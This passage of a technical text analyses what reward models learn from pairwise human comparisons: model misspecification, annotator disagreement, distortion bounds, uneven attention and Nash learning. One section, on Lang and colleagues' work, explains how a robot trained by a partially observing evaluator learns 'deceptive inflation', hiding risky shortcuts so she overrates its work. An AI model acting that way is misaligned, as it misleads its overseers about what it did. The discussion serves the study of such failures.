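One carefully designed question could be enough for the glasses. We could ask the owner whether she would press a button that finishes the job immediately but has a stated risk of smashing the glasses, or would rather leave them on the table. Impatience doesn't affect her answer because every outcome is immediate, and she can't misjudge the risk because she is told it. If she presses the button whenever the risk is below one in three, and only then, an accident is twice as bad as success is good. That rules out the rational, perverse and fixed explanations in the first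 table. Her behaviour at the table is then evidence about her planner. If she knows the accident rate and discounts exponentially, she rushes only because her discount factor is below 0.7.

A much weaker assumption rules out the perverse twin. The designer needs to trust only one choice, such as her preference for a finished job over a pile of broken glass. That choice doesn't determine the size of the penalty, and neither it nor the button question shows whether she wants the robot to sweep up afterwards.

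Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar case from poker. Alice calls a bet, either because she wants money and thinks her cards will win, or because she wants to flatter Bob and judges from his confidence that he will win. Her behaviour in a hand where she knew his cards would show which reason is right. Reading the algorithm in her head could also show this, but only if somebody knew what its variables stood for. They call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them. For example, the same record would also fit an owner who answered every question perversely.

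A trusted choice can also leave open which of two conflicting preferences the robot should serve. Suppose the owner says today that she wants the glasses moved carefully tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, she rushes. The designer has to decide which choice counts, and can't settle this by collecting more data about her behaviour.

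## What if the assumed model of the people who compare is wrong?

People who compare options can differ from the learner's model of them, just as demonstrators can. They may judge clips by regret instead of summed reward, as the delivery task suggested. They may also disagree with one another, examine some pairs more closely than others, or see only part of what happened. The Bradley–Terry model may then be unable to reproduce their answers with any reward. Developers usually fit the model anyway, and the fit still converges as the data grow, but the reward it converges to depends on which pairs people compared.

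### The closest available reward

For two answers y and y' to the same prompt, let q(y, y') be the share of their comparisons that y wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, assume nothing about where these shares come from. They prove that, with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit picks the reward r that minimises

Σ w(y, y') · KL( q(y, y') ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')) ),

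where the sum runs over pairs of answers, w(y, y') is the share of the data that each pair makes up, and KL is the divergence between the true and predicted chances of a win. If some reward reproduces every share, the sum can reach zero and the fit recovers the shares of all compared pairs. Otherwise the fit is a compromise, and it is most accurate on the pairs that people compared most often.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives a test for whether an exact fit exists: the log-odds must add up to zero around every cycle of answers. For example, if the log-odds of A over B and of B over C are both 1, those of C over A must be −2.

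A group of people can fail this test even if each member is perfectly consistent, as *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out. Suppose a third of annotators rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and the rest rank C above A above B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fit gives the three answers the same score. But if four in five comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. If most comparisons were between B and C, B would come first, even though the annotators' opinions are the same.

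Real votes contain some cycles of this kind, though the effect is small. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* tests this on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely produce as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). The best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, out of at most 1. The evidence for cycles was weaker (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side. Because these votes combine many prompts and voters, they don't show how well one reward fits the answers to a single prompt.

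A good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure what people value. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are statistically independent of each other. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among preferred answers and its frequency among rejected ones. A developer can produce such data without asking anyone to compare answers, by labelling one chatbot's answers as preferred and another's as rejected. If the first chatbot writes longer answers, the fitted reward will favour length. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the model may fit poorly when each preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one.

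### When annotators disagree

Suppose 51% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 10. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 51% of comparisons, and the fitted reward for A is 0.04 higher than for B. But A's average value is 0.51 and B's is 4.9. A chatbot that always gives A provides 4.39 less value per answer, on average, than one that always gives B. More comparisons only make the learner more likely to rank A first.

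Annotators' mistakes can help here. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, those who prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B almost always choose B, so B wins 63% of comparisons. When β exceeds about 3.9, annotators make fewer mistakes and A wins the majority again.

With more than two answers, we can find the order of the scores from the condition for a best fit. If each answer has its own score, the fit must predict the right total number of wins for each one:

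Σ_j w_ij q_ij = Σ_j w_ij σ(r_i − r_j) for every answer i.

If all pairs are equally common, adding half a win to both sides for an answer's comparison with itself makes the right side the same increasing function of r_i for every answer. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher score. The Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others, gives the same order.

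In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) prove this result for hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the learner's data, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they applied to a particular pair. They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution can be a sign that hidden context matters, but it doesn't determine whose preferences the chatbot should follow.

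The Borda count depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the data also includes an answer C that everyone ranks just below B. B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 74.5%, while A wins 51% of its comparisons with each of them. The fit now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This corrects the earlier mistake, but adding a slightly worse copy of A would favor A instead. A developer whose chatbot generates many variants of one answer may change the ranking by accident.

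### How much average value this can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be for people on average. They assume that each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

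A calculation with two answers shows why distortion can grow with β. Suppose a share p of people prefer A by a small amount u, and the rest prefer B by 1. If β is large, A wins half of all comparisons when p is about 1/(2σ(βu)). B's average value is then larger than A's by a factor of

(1 − p)/(pu) ≈ tanh(βu/2)/u,

which approaches β/2 as u shrinks. With β = 10, for instance, A can win when a little over 95% of people prefer it by 0.01 and the others prefer B by 1, even though B is worth about five times as much on average.

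Gölz and colleagues prove that, with many answers to choose from, no method that learns from such comparisons can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β even without a KL constraint. With one, the distortion can grow exponentially in β or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. These are worst cases, and β is small when people often choose the answer they value less. But if people choose consistently, a developer who wants to know how strongly they feel has to ask for something other than comparisons, such as how much they would pay, which Whitfill and Slocum collected.

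### Finding the groups

A developer might hope to discover the groups of annotators first and decide afterwards how to weigh them. If each person judges only one pair, this can be impossible. Consider two populations whose members never make mistakes:

| Population | Half of the people rank | The other half rank | Each pair splits | Always in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50/50 | B |
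| Second | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50/50 | A |

Both populations give the same results no matter how many comparisons are collected. If people value their first choice at 10, their second at 9 and their last at 0, the best compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, each with an average value of 9. The other two answers average 5 or less. A single question asking people to rank all three answers would distinguish the populations, because the middle answer differs.

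*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports more generally that pairwise choices do not identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. An alternative is to record which annotator made each choice, since one consistent person's choices on all three pairs amount to a ranking. Rankings of three don't always suffice. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so describing how common each order is takes 23 independent numbers, and rankings of three supply at most 20. Rankings also don't solve the case of the 51% and the 49%, because they don't show that one group cares ten times as much.

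Other estimators assume that people agree about the reward but differ in reliability. In Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, a person with known characteristics x prefers answer y to y' with probability

σ( s(x) · (r(y) − r(y')) ),

where s(x) is that person's reliability. The algorithm alternates between improving its estimate of the reward and its estimate of s. Liu and colleagues prove that this converges to the true values and provides confidence intervals for the reward, but they need several conditions. Both r and s must be linear in known features, the data must vary enough in both people and answers, and the two sets of parameters must interact only weakly. The algorithm must also start within a certain distance of the truth.

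Such a model helps if some annotators are experts and others are careless, but it can treat a real disagreement as a difference in reliability. Suppose, in the earlier example of the 51% and the 49%, that β = 1 and x records which group a person belongs to. If the designer fixes the first group's reliability at 1, the model fits perfectly with A better by 1 and a reliability of −10 for the second group. The learner then treats nearly half the annotators as people who reliably choose the worse answer. If the designer fixes the second group's reliability at 1 instead, the model fits equally well with B better by 10 and a reliability of −0.1 for the first group. Both versions predict every probability correctly, so a convention about scale determines whose preferences count as the reward.

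### When attention varies between pairs

People who agree completely may still notice some differences more easily than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models this by giving each pair its own attention multiplier β_ij and a default leaning η_ij, so that the log-odds of preferring i to j are

η_ij + β_ij (R_i − R_j).

In its main example, A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0, and people have no default leanings. B and C might have almost the same wording, so C's mistake is easy to spot, while A takes a different approach that requires careful reading. The table shows one version of the example.

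| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The better answer wins most comparisons in every pair. But if all three pairs are equally common, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, because B beats C easily. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so a chatbot trained to maximise them gives B.

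The fitted reward still ranks answers correctly if attention is the same for every pair and people have no default leanings, because it is then the true reward multiplied by a constant. Even with uneven attention, the ranking is correct when all pairs are equally common and better answers win more comparisons in total. Leaving out a pair can also help. Without the comparisons of A and C, the data contain no cycle and the fit matches both remaining pairs exactly, with A at 2.4, B at 2 and C at 0. Adding those comparisons makes the ranking worse, even though the majority judges A and C correctly.

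A bias toward a default can do harm even when it doesn't make people's preferences cyclic. If people favour a familiar format by the same amount in every comparison, a reward that includes a bonus for that format fits their choices perfectly, so testing the fit won't reveal the problem. The reward will then rank a worse answer in the familiar format above a better one in another format whenever the bonus is larger than the real difference between them.

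Collecting more comparisons can make up for low attention, but it takes many of them and works only if people pay some attention to the difference between the answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two answers is better grows as 1/β_ij² when the attended difference is small, so halving attention quadruples the number needed. Even with many comparisons, an even split can mean either that the two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference.

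Response times may help to separate these explanations. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A choice contained 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time contained 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, the experimenters knew the right answers, and developers who compare chatbots usually don't. Nobody has shown that slow answers mean the same thing when people read long texts.

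### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An attentive evaluator can also be wrong because she can't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) considers a person who sees only observations, forms beliefs about what really happened, and compares clips by their expected return under those beliefs. The learner wrongly assumes that she sees everything, so with unlimited data it learns to score each clip by the return she believes it had.

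For example, suppose the owner of the glasses watches through a camera that shows the table but not the floor or the cupboard. When the robot rushes, she sees only that the table is empty, and she thinks there is a 5% chance of an accident. She therefore values the clip at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, whether or not there was an accident. She knows that careful work is safe, so she values it correctly at 8. A robot trained on her comparisons learns to rush. She believes she gets 8.5 per job on average, but the true accident rate is 10%, so she gets 7.

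Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy trained in this way isn't truly optimal, it must show at least one of two symptoms compared with an optimal policy. The proof is short when the policy determines what the owner sees without further chance. Let J be a policy's true return and J_obs the return that she believes it has. Then

J_obs − J = (average overestimate) − (average underestimate).

The trained policy has at least as high a J_obs as the optimal policy but a lower J, so J_obs minus J is larger for the trained policy. The human evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. More overestimation is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation is called overjustification. Rushing out of view is an example of deceptive inflation, although the theorem does not require the robot to intend to deceive.

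Overjustification means giving up too much reward to make good work visible. Suppose the owner can't see careful work either, and believes it ends in an accident at the second step one time in ten. She values it at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−16) = 5.6. If the robot can hold every glass up to the camera, which lowers the reward by 1, she values the visible work at its true worth of 7. The robot therefore shows her the glasses, although the unseen work was worth 8.

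The learner can correct such errors if it knows the evaluator's beliefs. In the first example, it would treat her value of 8.5 for an empty table as 0.95x + 0.05y, where x is the reward for success and y the reward for an accident. It can infer from her judgments of careful work that x = 10, so y = −20, and a robot that knows the true accident rate will then take care. But if the learner could not determine x separately from any clip, it could not rule out x = 9 and y = −1, which would make rushing look better than care. Lang and colleagues show that even a perfect model of the person's beliefs removes this ambiguity only in some tasks.

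A wrong model of the owner's beliefs can also make the correction useless. If the designer assumes that she knows the true accident rate, the learner infers a penalty of only 5 and the robot still rushes. The learner inferred the same penalty from the demonstrations of an owner with the same false belief. Showing the owner the floor would remove the need to model her beliefs.

### Does a small error make the data requirement quadratic?

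The failures described so far concern unlimited data. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that a wrong model also greatly increases the number of comparisons needed. Let n be the number of items to rank, Δ the smallest gap between their scores, and γ the largest difference between a true choice probability and the best Bradley–Terry model's prediction. The claimed number rises from order n log n/Δ² when γ = 0 to at least order n²/γ² for any γ above zero.

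The claimed lower bound can't be right for small γ. An error of γ changes the chance of each answer by at most γ, so it changes the result of N comparisons with probability at most Nγ. In Guo's simulation with 100 items, 1,847 comparisons were enough when the model was correct. If γ is one in a million, Nγ is below 0.002, so those comparisons would still succeed with almost the same probability. The claimed bound would require about 10 quadrillion comparisons, up to a constant factor, and more as the model became more accurate. Guo's discussion of the theorem also places the transition near γ = Δ/n, which contradicts the claim about every positive γ.

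The proof sketch doesn't support the stated formula either. It bounds the information in one useful comparison by about 4Δ²/γ², allows at most 4 in n comparisons to be useful, and requires about n log 2 of information in total. Together, these steps imply that the number of comparisons needed is of order n²γ²/Δ², which approaches zero as γ does.

For larger γ, the claim is too optimistic. The proof allows an adversary to replace a share γ of each choice probability with anything. With Δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.08, the adversary can make two neighbouring items equally likely to beat each other, and equally likely to beat any given third item, whichever of the two is better. No amount of data will then reveal their order. Guo nevertheless suggests a budget of about 15,000 comparisons for an example with γ = 0.08.

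Guo's simulations show that some departures from the model greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. With 100 items, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number from 1,847 to 15,329. With 500 items, it rose from 19,412 to 387,241. At γ = 0.01, the number needed therefore grew about 25-fold when the number of items grew fivefold, as quadratic growth would predict. But this doesn't establish that the number jumps as soon as γ exceeds zero, or how it depends on γ. The setting is also narrow, because pairs are drawn uniformly at random and every item has a separate score, whereas a chatbot's reward model shares its parameters across all answers.

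A simulation by Pukdee and colleagues suggests that a wrong model need not slow the fit. They trained networks on data that followed the Bradley–Terry model and on data altered to violate it but with the same closest-fitting reward. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error relative to that reward was 0.10 on the Bradley–Terry data and 0.07 on the altered data. But the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley–Terry data and 6.6 on the altered data, because even the closest-fitting reward gives wrong probabilities for the altered data.

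### A game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the search for a reward that explains every comparison. Raheja and Pochhi credit Munos and colleagues with formulating it as a game in which two policies each give an answer and a person picks the better one. As in the version of greedy sampling for choices that fit no reward, the learner estimates the choice probabilities directly. It then looks for a policy π* such that

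P(π* beats π) ≥ ½ for every policy π.

Such a policy always exists when the number of answers is finite, because the game is zero-sum and treats both players alike. For the three groups whose preferences form a cycle, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. A chatbot that always gave A would lose to C in two thirds of comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi also cite an algorithm, EGPO, whose final policy converges to the solution, so the developer doesn't have to average over earlier policies.

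The guarantee holds whatever produced the choice probabilities, provided the learner knows them. The game also avoids two of the problems with Bradley–Terry fits. In the attention example, it selects A, because A beats both B and C. Its solution also doesn't change if we add a slightly worse copy of an answer or compare one pair more often than another. With finite data, the learner still needs good coverage.

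The game also handles strong minority preferences badly. When 51% of people slightly prefer A and 49% strongly prefer B, its solution is always to give A, which lowers average value from 4.9 to 0.51. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning still has the best possible worst-case guarantee, a distortion of about β/2, which holds for any way of sampling pairs and any KL constraint. This is an advantage over RLHF, but the guarantee is weak when people choose consistently, because β is then large.

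Dropping the reward has another drawback when actions have uncertain results, because the action that wins most comparisons may not have the highest expected return. Suppose a successful rush is worth 10, an accident −20 and careful work 8, and the owner of the glasses sees everything and follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. A successful rush beats careful work in 88% of comparisons, and 90% of rushes succeed, so rushing wins 79% of comparisons overall. The game therefore selects rushing, although its expected return is only 7. It would still select rushing until 43% of rushes ended in an accident, when the expected return would be about −3. A learner that fitted a reward to the same comparisons would find the right values and choose careful work.
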